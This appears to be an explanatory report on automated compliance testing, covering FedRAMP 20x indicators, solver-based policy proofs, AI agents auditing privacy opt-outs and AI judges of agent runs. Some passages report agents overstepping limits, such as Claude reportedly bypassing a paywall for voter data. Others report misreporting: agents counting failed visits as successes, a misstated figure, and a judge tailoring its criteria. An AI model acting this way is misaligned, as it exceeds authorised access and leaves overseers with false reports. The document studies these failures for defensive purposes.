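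Providers have to supply the results in a machine-readable format, so that an agency's software can use them without someone reading hundreds of pages. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) calls for a version for people and a version in JSON, a text format that labels each value. At the level that most services seek, providers must also include daily measurements for each indicator, going back up to a year where they exist. These measurements can reveal errors in a list. For example, if the number of administrators falls from seven to six on a day when nobody left or changed jobs, an assessor has reason to ask whether the list is missing someone.

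The indicators have changed several times. Teuscher counted 51 items in the first pilot, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 2* lists 61 for moderate-impact services in the second. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from 60 to 46 in May 2026, partly because ten indicators about FedRAMP's own procedures became ordinary rules. The same revision dropped the separate indicator for multi-factor login. According to FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers should now use secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise strong passwords with a phishing-resistant second factor. A checking program that still required a password plus a security key would wrongly fail an administrator who had switched to a passwordless method.

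The final rules sort services into four classes. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets the checking intervals, and a separate ruleset from FedRAMP (2026) sets the amount of automation:

| Class | Closest older level | Interval for checking machine-based resources | Automated methods for each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 1 month, recommended | Optional |
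| B | Low | 7 days, required | At least 1, recommended |
| C | Moderate | 3 days, required | At least 2, required |
| D | High | None given | At least 4, required |

For classes B to D, providers must check everything that is not machine-based at least every three months. The intervals become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. Under the older Rev 5 process, providers must do these checks every month for classes C and D.

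Checking every three days is much better than checking once a year, but it can still miss short-lived changes. If an administrator turns off multi-factor login for two hours at a random time, a check that runs every 72 hours has about a 3 percent chance of running during that period. Catching such changes reliably takes a log of changes or a check that each change triggers. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, automatic checks on samples of new or significantly changed resources. It does require providers to treat a failure of the checking process as a vulnerability, so a provider whose query has stopped working cannot just leave the last passing result in place.

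### How much the pilots automated

Teuscher cites an early FedRAMP goal of automatically validating at least 80 percent of requirements. AWS reports that the second pilot required automated validation for at least 70 percent of indicators, which would be 43 of the 61 at the moderate level. Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), an interview with a senior assessor at a firm that audits cloud services, says FedRAMP reportedly sent back packages that fell below about 70 percent.

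These percentages do not measure coverage, so the program that missed the contractor would still count as automating its indicator. According to Schellman, a provider that says a control is fully automated must show that the automation covers every way into the system, so a check of multi-factor login must include the company's remote-access network, web application and mobile app. Most providers are "partially automated", and the assessor must then explain in writing where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate.

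The final rules for Class C go further than the pilot and call for two automated methods for every indicator. A second method is valuable if it uses different evidence, such as login records alongside account settings, because two programs that both read the Admins group will both miss the contractor.

The requirement also fits some indicators badly. One is that the provider persistently reviews and demonstrates executive support for its security goals. AWS lists it among the indicators that need documents or human review. A program can easily confirm that the minutes of a quarterly meeting exist, but treating them as proof of executive support would be over-claiming, in Rhodes's sense. FedRAMP's rules for the Security Decision Record seem to let a provider explain that automation is unnecessary for a particular measure, and it is unclear how this fits with a minimum of two methods. The security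 firm Coalfire reports that critics of the related rules on vulnerabilities similarly fear that companies will race to satisfy automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure.

FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* covers the first pilot, which ran from April to September 2025. FedRAMP received 26 complete packages and finished reviewing 13 of them during the pilot. It concluded that the approach could demonstrate a service's security in near real time, but also that the packages ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). Reviews went faster when providers defined what would count as a failure and when assessors had reviewed the checking code. However, assessors said they did not know how deep or broad their testing should be. Neither recap gives a false-pass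 rate, so the pilots are better evidence that companies can build these checks than that the checks are accurate.

Teuscher's field report describes the first pilot from a provider's perspective. Teuscher led several submissions and had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software. The work took only one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on earlier audits. Most of the evidence came through APIs and went to live dashboards, and a machine-readable file replaced the long written plan.

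Some of the savings came from changing the system instead of the check. Teuscher's team wanted to run only containers, which are packaged programs that need no separately managed operating system, but its vulnerability scanner normally ran on a server. The engineers got the scanner to run in a container too, so they didn't have to secure and check a set of operating systems. Teuscher also advises providers not to fear a "partial" result, because agencies need an accurate picture of the risk more than a perfect score. That is good advice, but a provider hoping to win government customers has an obvious reason to prefer a full pass. The report doesn't include a manual audit of the same systems for comparison, so we can't tell whether the automated checks missed anything.

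FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced on 25 June that 20x, previously a pilot, was open to providers generally, and that the older process would stop taking new applications on 11 June 2027. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by 3 November 2026 the AI company Perplexity had received the first Class C certification under the final rules, seven products had Class A certifications, and nearly 100 more had started the process. These figures exclude certifications from the pilots.

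### Tracing a green result to its source

FedRAMP tells assessors to examine two systems, the one that protects the service and the one that measures the protection. For an important result, its guidance sets out seven questions that lead from the source data to the final report. Applied to the administrator check, they might look like this:

| What the assessor asks | In the administrator example |
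|---|---|
| What is in scope? | Every account with administrator rights, including those of contractors and emergency accounts |
| Where does the data come from? | The platform's own permissions, or a group that someone maintains by hand? |
| How does the program collect and change it? | Does it read every page of results? Does it drop any accounts along the way? |
| What produces the verdict? | Does "uses" mean that the account has a security key, or that it cannot log in without one? Who can grant exceptions? |
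| What counts as failure? | One account without a second factor, but also an empty list |
| What happens after a failure? | Who receives the alert, and how soon do they act? |
| Does the report keep the result and its context? | Does the reader see "six of seven" or only a colour? |

An assessor who asked only the fourth question could read the code, find no error in it and still miss the contractor. FedRAMP therefore warns assessors not to rely on the dashboard alone. It can show green even when accounts are missing, the inventory is incomplete, a connection between tools is faulty or nobody has carried out a manual step. A red status may mean that the check is working and has found a real weakness.

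The guidance also says that "Automation is not proof by itself", and calls for particular scrutiny of opaque tools and code that nobody has reviewed. An AI-written query that no engineer has read would fall into this group. The simplest test is to take a safe copy of the system, create an administrator account without a second factor, and see whether the check fails.

FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for the second pilot, barred assessors from relying on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. It also required them to find out whether the provider was checking all the resources it had listed. That helps only if the list is complete, so the assessor needs another source to compare it with. An assessor may recommend clearer checks but should not design the provider's solution and then certify it, because this separation affects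 who is responsible for the result.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a measure is in place, from validation, which confirms that it works. In its example, a provider first verifies that the firewall has rules to block traffic and then validates that the firewall actually blocks it. The distinction also matters for privacy tools, since a company can install an opt-out tool that does nothing.

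### Proving that no request can break a rule

The administrator check looks at one account at a time, but what a system allows often depends on how several rules combine. A tester can try sample requests but not every possible one, because a policy may depend on user groups, file names, times of day and network addresses, and the older internet address format alone has about 4.3 billion addresses.

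Automated reasoning tools can cover all the combinations at once. They translate the policy into one logical formula and the forbidden outcome into another, then use a program called a solver to check whether any request satisfies both. If one does, the solver returns it as a counterexample. If none does, the tool has proved that no request the formulas can describe will break the rule. Amazon uses its tool Zelkova to do this for access policies on its cloud, while tools such as Batfish analyse which connections a network's routers and firewalls allow.

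As an invented example, take a policy with three lines about exporting a customer database:

- Administrators may export it.
- Members of the Backup group may export it.
- The system refuses any administrator who logged in without a second factor, even if another line gives permission.

The company wants to prove that nobody can export the database without a second factor. Let A mean that the requester is an administrator, B that the requester is in the Backup group, and M that the requester used a second factor. Then:

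allowed = (A or B) and not (A and not M)

violation = allowed and not M

A violation requires M to be false, which leaves four kinds of requester:

| Administrator? | In Backup group? | Can export without a second factor? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No, because no line permits it |
| Yes | No | No, because the third line refuses |
| Yes | Yes | No, because the third line refuses |
| No | Yes | Yes |

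The last row is the counterexample. A tester who tried the export only as an administrator would have seen a refusal every time and might have passed the policy. The company can fix the policy by changing the third line to refuse anyone without a second factor. The formula for "allowed" then becomes (A or B) and M. A violation would need M to be both true and false, which is impossible, so the solver will report that the property holds.

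Anyone can check this by hand when there are only three yes-or-no facts. Solvers are useful because they can check whole ranges of addresses and patterns of names without listing every address or name.

### Where the proof and the system can differ

The proof is about the formulas, so it holds for the running system only if they describe that system correctly and include everything that matters. If last month's copy of the database sits in another storage folder with its own policy, the proof does not apply to the copy. This is the same problem as the missing account. The property also covers only exports. A person who is allowed to edit the policy could delete the third line and then export the database, without making any request that the old policy should have refused while it was in force.

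The formulas must also treat each condition as the platform does. In the example, M is either true or false. On Amazon's cloud, however, a request signed with a long-term access key carries no value for multi-factor login, so a line that refuses requests marked "false" does not match it. A tool that allowed only for true and false would prove the corrected policy safe, but the platform would still accept exports from a Backup member with such a key. A tool built by experts on the platform should handle this case, but an ad hoc formula written by an AI model might not.

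Network proofs have similar limits. Suppose a tool proves that no outside machine can open a connection to the database, because only the web server may do so. An intruder who takes over the web server can still reach the database through that permitted connection. The proof is correct, but it covers only direct connections, and the company probably cared about indirect access too.

Finally, a proof about a configuration assumes that the system has loaded that configuration and enforces it. An engineer may have changed the firewall by hand since the tool read its settings, or the firewall's software may have a fault. In FedRAMP's firewall example, the proof is very strong evidence that the right rules are in place, but it is not evidence that the firewall is blocking traffic. Checking that requires looking at the traffic or trying to get through the firewall.

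### When an AI writes the formula

Someone also has to translate the written requirement into logic, and an AI model can now do this in seconds. Suppose the company's rule says, "Exporting customer data requires a second factor." The model sees that the policy's third line is about administrators and translates the rule as "no administrator can export the database without a second factor". Applied to the original, faulty policy, the violation formula becomes:

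violation = allowed and A and not M

The third line rules this out, so the solver correctly proves the property it was given. But the Backup group can still export the database with only a password, and the company now has a mathematical proof that appears to show it can't.

A smaller mistake can have the same effect. If the model writes "Administrators" where the directory has "Admins", no request will come from a member of "Administrators", and the solver will quickly prove that no such request breaks the rule. An AI can also leave out part of a requirement, as one did with the three-clause obligation in Rhodes's study.

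A better solver cannot correct any of these mistakes, but a solver can help people find them. An engineer can use it to search for a request that satisfies the formula's conditions. If none exists, the proof holds only because it covers no requests. The engineer can also put a known violation into a copy of the policy and confirm that the proof fails.

Another method is to have two models translate the rule separately, then use the solver to find a request on which the translations disagree. For the export rule, it would find a request from a Backup member without a second factor. A lawyer who cannot read the formulas can say whether the rule should allow that person to export the data. But if both models make the same mistake, as the models in Rhodes's study sometimes did, the solver will find no disagreement.

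## Testing a live service by using it

For 40 days in late 2023, when people clicked the cookie-preferences link on the website of Todd Snyder, a clothing retailer, a consent banner appeared at the side of the screen and instantly disappeared, before they could opt out. The same configuration fault also made the site ignore opt-out signals from browsers, according to the regulator's decision as quoted in Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The company agreed to pay $345,178 and change its practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Fines Clothing Retailer $345,000* (2025).

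A document check would probably have passed Todd Snyder, whose site linked to an outside supplier's opt-out tool. A configuration check might have found the fault, but only if someone had written a rule about that setting. A tester could have found it just by clicking the link. According to the decision, the company "would have known" about the fault if it had been monitoring its website, but it relied on outside tools without "validating their operation".

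According to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, customers had to submit their name, email address, country and a photograph of themselves holding an identity document to opt out. A visit would also have exposed this requirement, which conflicts with the rule against asking for unnecessary information.

A single test on a random day of the year would have had only an 11 percent chance of falling within those 40 days. A weekly test would have found the fault within seven days, but few companies would pay a person to click the same link every week.

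### How an agent carries out the test

An AI agent that tests a website works in a loop. It receives the page's code and a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking a link, and then receives the resulting page. To test an opt-out process, it might start at the home page, follow a link to the privacy policy, and learn there that opt-out requests go through a form.

The agent then goes through the steps as a customer would. Some forms show later questions only after the user has answered earlier ones, so the agent has to fill in each page to find out whether the last page requires a photograph. It may also need to compare visits. To test whether refusing cookies has any effect, for example, it has to compare a visit where it refuses them with one where it doesn't, starting each in a browser with no cookies from earlier visits.

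As the agent works, the software around it records the pages, the actions and the network traffic (the data passing between the browser and other computers). Screenshots alone are not enough, because a page can confirm an opt-out while a script on it keeps sending the visitor's details to an advertiser.

The recording method can greatly change the result. Dawoud and colleagues looked for third-party cookies on 998 websites in two ways. They identified 4.3 percent of all cookies as third-party by checking each cookie's domain, and 40.4 percent by checking whose script had set it. Outside scripts often set cookies under the visited site's domain, so a checker that looked only at domains would have missed about nine in ten of the third-party cookies that the two methods found together.

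Finally, the checker compares the record with each predicate. Sometimes a count is enough, such as the number of advertising cookies after a refusal. Other times a person or an AI judge has to interpret the record.

### An agent on 456 data brokers' websites

Sun and colleagues measured how well their agent, which ran on GPT-5, could find dark patterns on the websites of 456 data brokers. Dark patterns are interface designs that mislead or obstruct users. The agent looked for them as it followed each broker's procedure for requesting one's data.

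For comparison, a person in California first went through the procedure by hand on 100 of the sites, chosen at random. Two people independently labelled the dark patterns in the recordings of the first 20 sites and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). After discussing their disagreements, they reached a kappa of 0.74 on another 20 sites, and one of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone. So some of the agent's apparent mistakes are probably cases on which two careful people would disagree.

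The agent's instructions made a large difference. Given only definitions of the dark patterns, it found 60 percent of those the people had labelled. Telling it to act as an auditor raised this to 73 percent, but half of its reports were wrong. When given example scenarios and shown how to reason about each one, it found 74 percent, and 88 percent of its reports were correct.

These averages conceal wide differences between the eight types of dark pattern:

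| Dark pattern | Example | Cases found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | Distracting elements draw attention away from the request | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Adding steps | A separate request for each email address | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Creating barriers | A demand for a government ID | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Ambiguous links | An "access request" link that leads only to an opt-out | 76.2% | 94.1% |
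| Information without context | Access instructions that appear only under "Contact Us" | 75.7% | 93.3% |
| Privacy maze | Instructions scattered over several pages | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Conflicting information | One page accepts requests by email and another does not | 71.0% | 95.7% |
| Hidden information | A rights section that leaves out a way to submit requests | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The agent did best when all the evidence was on one screen. It did much worse when it had to notice that something was missing, and its false-pass rate for hidden information was about 60 percent. These errors also affect estimates of how common hidden information is. Of the other 356 sites, the agent reported hidden information on 21 percent of those it completed. If its error rates there were the same as on the first 100, the true figure would be about 44 percent.

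When the agent correctly identified a dark pattern, its explanation almost always pointed to the right evidence, so a human reviewer could confirm its reports quickly. But the reviewer would have nothing to review for the patterns the agent missed.

The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Sun and colleagues drew many of the example scenarios from the same 100 sites they tested the agent on, and nobody labelled the other 356 sites by hand.

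### When the agent doesn't finish

The accuracy figures also cover only the visits that the agent completed. According to the browser software's success flag, the agent completed 95 percent of visits to the first 100 sites and 89 percent of visits to the rest. But it sometimes stopped partway through a form and still counted the visit as a success, so Sun and colleagues required it to report specific kinds of failure. The completion rates then fell to 87 and 79 percent. The agent supplied these reports itself and may still have counted some failed visits as successes, so the true rates could be lower, although such mistakes were rare in pilot tests.

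An unfinished visit should count as an abstention. If a checker records it as "no problems found", the share of dark patterns it misses on the first 100 sites rises from 26 percent to about 35 percent, assuming unfinished sites have as many dark patterns as finished ones. The site may also have caused the failure. Sun and colleagues counted a visit as failed when the agent could not find the request procedure, but a customer might not have found it either.

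Crashes, timeouts and similar technical faults caused 27 percent of the unfinished visits, and CAPTCHAs and other security barriers caused 26 percent. In another 24 percent, the agent reached a form but did not get all the questions to appear. Most of the rest involved procedures the agent couldn't find or instructions in formats it couldn't use, such as some PDFs. Only 5 percent came from errors in the agent's planning.

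Even when the agent completed a visit, it could miss things. Its screenshots didn't show the contents of collapsed sections it never opened, and it sometimes overlooked links disguised as ordinary text. Sun and colleagues suspect that it also lost details during long visits, because the software compressed its record of earlier pages. An agent without the first page's full instructions may not notice that the fifth page contradicts them.

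The agent also made mistakes in reasoning about what it had seen. A broker has good reason to confirm someone's identity before handing over their data, but a demand for a biometric scan may be excessive. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents mark borderline cases as uncertain.

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one would probably miss fewer contradictions. Better reasoning would help less with the technical faults and security barriers that together caused more than half of the unfinished visits. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to select cases for human review. Each check costs about 52 cents per site, so a company could run one on its own website every day for about $190 a year.

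### Refusing cookies and counting what remains

A fixed program can be enough when the test is nearly the same on every site. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) used a program called UMBRA to test cookie banners on 14,000 websites in 2025. UMBRA finds the banner, identifies its buttons by their wording and position in the page's code, and records the cookies when the page loads, after accepting, after refusing and after closing the banner. After a refusal, it waits 30 seconds to give slow scripts time to run.

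About 12,000 of the sites loaded, and UMBRA extracted a banner from 1,960 of them. Of those 1,960 sites, 470 (24 percent) still set cookies after the refusal. The share was similar in the European, American and global samples, though the American sample contained only 84 banners.

Some of the 470 sites may not have broken any law. As Singh and colleagues describe the rule, any cookie counts as a failure, which would include one that only remembers the visitor's refusal. A narrower rule, which looks for additional cookies after the refusal, flagged only about 10 percent of the banners. Changing only the rule can therefore more than double the number of failures.

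Singh and colleagues report that UMBRA identified seven types of dark pattern with 92 to 99 percent accuracy on 500 hand-labelled websites. The labellers worked from UMBRA's own snapshots of the banners, so this test would not reveal banners that UMBRA had failed to capture. It also did not cover the rule about cookies after refusal. For that, the researchers compared the cookies UMBRA recorded with those a simpler program collected. The two sets matched, which is good evidence that UMBRA records cookies accurately but doesn't show whether those cookies were allowed.

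The six configurations in Dawoud and colleagues' program, PrivAudit, were an ordinary Chrome browser and five others that each added one protection:

- blocking third-party cookies
- sending "Do Not Track", an older signal that the California law does not make binding
- sending the legally binding opt-out signal
- running an ad blocker
- using an extension that rejects cookie banners

Each visit began in a fresh browser located in California.

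The binding signal reduced advertising cookies by 55 percent on sites subject to the California law and by 56 percent on sites outside it, so the drop is poor evidence that the law changed what these websites do. Do Not Track also reduced advertising cookies by 34 percent on the sites subject to the law. Some of these differences could be chance, because the results come from a single crawl and the cookies on a page can vary between visits. To test one website, it would be better to make several ordinary visits, without opting out, and see how much the cookie count varies.

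The finding that 39 percent of sites claiming to honour the signal showed no reduction also depends on which sites are included. The figure is 43 of the 110 sites that set advertising cookies both with and without the signal, so it leaves out any site that stopped setting them altogether. Dawoud and colleagues had cookie data for 151 sites that made the claim, and 43 is 28 percent of those, which is still a lot of sites for a regulator to look into.

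Such gaps can be expensive. Dawoud and colleagues cite the health website Healthline, which paid $1.55 million in a case that involved sharing data after people had opted out and using banners that did not disable tracking as claimed.

### Limits of testing from outside

The sites that a tester can't enter may differ from the ones it can. UMBRA skipped websites that barred it in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise their agent or get around CAPTCHAs. Those decisions were reasonable, but a website that blocks bots then avoids this kind of audit, whether or not it means to. A company can let an agent past the CAPTCHA on its own site, but the test then leaves out a step that customers have to complete. A site may also recognise a tester and treat it differently from other visitors.

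Customers do not all get the same service either. Some websites show opt-out links only to visitors who appear to be in California, so a tester in Ohio could wrongly fail a compliant site. Banners can differ between phones and computers, and PrivAudit did not test pages that require a login. Testing only in English can also miss differences between languages. When AI chatbots were tested on voting questions, 32 percent of the questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English, according to Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

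Testing a live service can also harm it. An agent that submits a thousand privacy requests creates work for the people who answer them, and an agent testing an online shop might buy something or delete a real customer's account. Sun and colleagues kept their agent's traffic low and never submitted a privacy request. For riskier tests, a company can supply accounts with no real customer data and set a spending limit of zero.

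The tester also needs legal permission, and an agent may exceed it. In October 2026, Curi and Isenstadt reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Anthropic said its model had obtained the data on its own. Georgia officials said the data was publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system (Compton, 2026, *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms*). Even if no harm resulted, an auditor would not want its agent to bypass a paywall without permission. Written instructions may not keep an agent within its limits, so it is safer to have the surrounding software block every address and action that the client has not approved.

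Some of the most important effects appear only after the customer has sent the request. Sun and colleagues stopped before that point, so they could find obstructive forms but not brokers that ignore requests. A test that ends at the confirmation page also can't show whether a company stops selling the customer's data within the 15-business-day limit. Even a website that passes on the opt-out correctly may have partners that ignore it. Dawoud and colleagues cite an audit in which 90 percent of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out status that a common industry system made available to them.

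A longer test can reveal more. A volunteer in California could give a shop an email address used nowhere else, opt out, and watch that address for several months. If advertising from another company arrives well after the deadline, the shop or one of its suppliers has probably passed the address on. If nothing arrives, that is much weaker evidence that the shop complied, because a company could have bought the address and never used it.

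### Testing the version that people use

Even a careful test can examine the wrong version of a service. A shop's opt-out banner might correctly pass a test on a private copy of the website, then fail for customers because the shop published the site with a different setting.

This mistake is easy to make with AI chatbots, because the same model is often available in more than one way. The public uses a website or app, where the company may add instructions, web search, warnings and links. Software developers can send questions to the model through an API, which is convenient for a tester with thousands of questions but may leave out some of those additions. For example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a pop-up that Anthropic announced in 2024 to direct people who asked its chatbot about elections to a voting-information site. A test that collected only the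 model's text would have missed the pop-up even if it worked.

This became a point of dispute before the American midterm elections in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. The testers asked questions exactly as Google's autocomplete worded them. Gardner reports that in an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four, and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

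In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) reports that Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among Anthropic's safeguards. If those safeguards work only in the consumer app, a test through the developer interface would give false fails. Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when it called the results of another chatbot test "meaningless" because they did not reflect what people normally experience, according to Fortune (2024).

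If the nonprofit's reply is correct, it largely answers the objection, because a safeguard that leaves the error rate about the same has not protected many voters. Gardner's summary does not give separate error rates for the two interfaces, so readers can't use it to judge how close the "comparable" rates were. Anthropic said that safeguards "may" have been inactive, which leaves open whether they were and how many answers they would have corrected.

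A tester can settle this by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and comparing the answers one by one, since similar totals can hide different errors. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the developer version gets 33 wrong and the web version gets 31 wrong. If they both miss only 10 of the same questions, then one version is right and the other wrong on 44 questions. The developer version's results would be close to the web version's overall error rate, but they wouldn't reliably show whether a voter in Michigan using the web version will get the right deadline.

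Testing only the web version would not cover every user either. If a newspaper builds a voting guide on the developer interface, its readers get whatever safeguards that interface and the newspaper provide. For them, the newspaper's guide is the deployed system, and a pass for Anthropic's own app would be little evidence that the guide would pass too.

The version can also change during a test. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of answers to voters' questions, found that Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. The change varied by topic and seemed to affect election questions the most. An average over the whole study would have mixed results from two different products, and a pass in January might not have applied to what voters saw in March.

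A test record should include the date, the interface, the version if the company discloses it, the tester's location and language, and whether the tester was logged in. When one of these changes, someone has to decide whether the old result still applies. For a website or chatbot that changes without notice, running the test again is usually simpler.

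## How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An agent that has tested a shop's opt-out form might return 50 screenshots, a log of every click and a closing message saying the request went through. Someone still has to decide whether it did. If a fixed procedure can't settle that, a checker can give the agent's goal and the record to an AI judge, which returns a verdict.

The best measurements of how well AI judges work come from tests of computer-use agents, which operate websites and apps through the screen as a person would. Developers give an agent a task, such as finding the cheapest flight, and a judge decides from the record whether the agent completed it. Developers use the verdicts to compare agents and choose training examples, so they have good reason to measure how often the judge is wrong.

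Much of this applies to compliance checks, since both jobs involve reading a long visual record and separating what happened from what the agent reported. The main difference is who is at fault when a task fails. Failing to book a flight counts against the agent, but an agent that can't opt out may have made a mistake or run into an illegal obstacle, and a regulator needs to know which.

### The Universal Verifier

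Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge called the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model writes a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. It sees only the task, not what the agent did.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion.
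3. For each criterion, the system picks the few most relevant screenshots, and a model writes down what they show.
4. The system drops criteria that turned out not to apply. If the task was to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop had none, only one of the two purchases counts.
5. A model scores the criteria from the log of actions alone, then again with the screenshots. If the agent's account conflicts with the screenshots, the screenshots take precedence.
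6. A separate search looks for side effects that nobody asked for.
7. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This outcome verdict is separate from the points, which measure how well the agent worked.
8. The system classifies any mistakes and finds the step where each one happened.

An early version of the verifier wrote and scored the criteria in one step, and the model tended to tailor the criteria to what the agent could meet. AI-written criteria can also require more than the user asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and some songs by the performers. The old criteria also required ticket information and web links, so they failed an agent that had done what the user asked. Better criteria accounted for roughly half of the verifier's improvement during development.

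In a compliance check, an invented criterion leads to false fails and a missing one to false passes.

Selecting evidence for each criterion spares models from having to find one important detail among dozens of screenshots at once. But it takes a lot of computing, and a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65 calls to AI models. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a standard score by 6.2 percent, although the page the agent had opened gave the figure as 2.8 percent. The verifier caught the error, which Rosset and colleagues think even people would probably miss.

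The separation of process from outcome is especially useful for compliance, because it helps to show whether a failed test is evidence against the website. Applied to an opt-out form, the two scores might work like this:

| What happened | Process | Outcome | Sensible verdict on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent filled in the form and the site confirmed the request | Success | Success | Pass for the form, but not for what the company does with the data |
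| The agent filled in the form correctly and the site rejected it | Success | Failure | Probably a fail |
| A CAPTCHA stopped the agent | Success | Failure | Abstain, because a customer might have got through |
| The agent followed the wrong link and gave up | Failure | Failure | Abstain, because the agent never tested the form |

The two middle rows have the same scores, so the judge also needs the diagnosis from the last step.

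The search for side effects covers things that no list of criteria could anticipate. One agent that was asked to compare delivery times for a vehicle part also put the part in the shopping cart. In an opt-out test, an agent that ticked a box agreeing to marketing emails would have changed what it was supposed to measure.

### How many false passes it gives

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the log of actions. WebJudge reads the log and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. All three judged 140 runs that Microsoft's experts had labelled and 106 that outside annotators had labelled for the firm Browserbase. The false-fail rate below is the share of successful runs that the judge marked as failures.

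| Judge | Model | False-pass rate, Microsoft runs | False-fail rate, Microsoft runs | False-pass rate, Browserbase runs | False-fail rate, Browserbase runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

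The Universal Verifier's advantage comes from both its design and its model, although Rosset and colleagues credit only the design. Giving WebVoyager's judge a newer model cut its false-pass rate on the Microsoft runs from 45 to 10 percent. When the Universal Verifier ran on GPT-4o, it passed 36 percent of the failed runs. The design made more difference on the Browserbase runs, where both older judges still passed more than a quarter of the failed runs after the model upgrade.

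The 1 percent figure is probably optimistic. Microsoft's expert developed the verifier on those same 140 runs over 32 experiments, and only about 60 of the runs were failures. The 8 percent from the Browserbase runs is a better guide to how the verifier will perform on new cases.

The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded. The verifier passed about 12 of those and about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong even though its false-pass rate was 8 percent.

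The Browserbase labels also need some care, because the rates above use labels that annotators reconsidered after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. They had first judged each run without seeing the verdict. The verifier's agreement with the reconsidered labels was a kappa of 0.58, about the same as the agreement between annotators. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is based on this result. With the initial labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The verifier had failed 62 percent of the runs that people initially accepted.

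Its false-pass rate was less affected, at 5 percent on those initial labels. The verifier is strict whichever labels one uses, but people mostly came to share its strictness after reading its reasons. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments, 31 from success to failure.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's answer when the task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the agent's own search results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident-sounding verdict. Showing people some wrong verdicts with equally detailed reasons would be a good way to find out. Until someone does, an auditor who reviews an AI judge's work should write down their own verdict before reading the judge's.

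### Can an AI design the judge?

Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent try to build the verifier. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, received the expert's design principles and about 3,000 lines of code, but had to write the roughly 2,000 lines of model instructions itself. The system discarded any change that raised the false-pass rate. The agent reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day, while the human expert had taken three weeks to reach about 0.7.

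The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording to address one error at a time. The expert drew general rules from the errors, such as separating minor flaws from critical failures, and these rules produced the large improvements. When the agent started from the expert's finished instructions, it improved on them. But identical instructions gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71 on different occasions, so part of that gain may be luck.

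Several newer Claude models have come out since, and one of them might close the gap. Testing this would still require cases labelled by people, because without them nobody could tell whether a change in the verdicts was an improvement.

### Looking inside the application

The Universal Verifier depends on what the agent's screenshots captured. A screenshot can show the right text in a document that the agent never saved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong that can open the file and check whether the text is there.

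Once the agent has finished, VeriCUA checks which apps, folders and databases the device has. It writes a list of requirements and picks a check for each one, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. It uses each result to help choose the next check. It then marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. VeriCUA passes the run if every essential requirement is met, fails it if any is unmet, and otherwise abstains.

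A judge that inspects the device before writing the requirements may tailor them to whatever the agent did, a risk the Universal Verifier avoids. VeriCUA guards against this with a rule that every essential requirement must come from the instruction. The inspection only helps to interpret the requirements and find the evidence.

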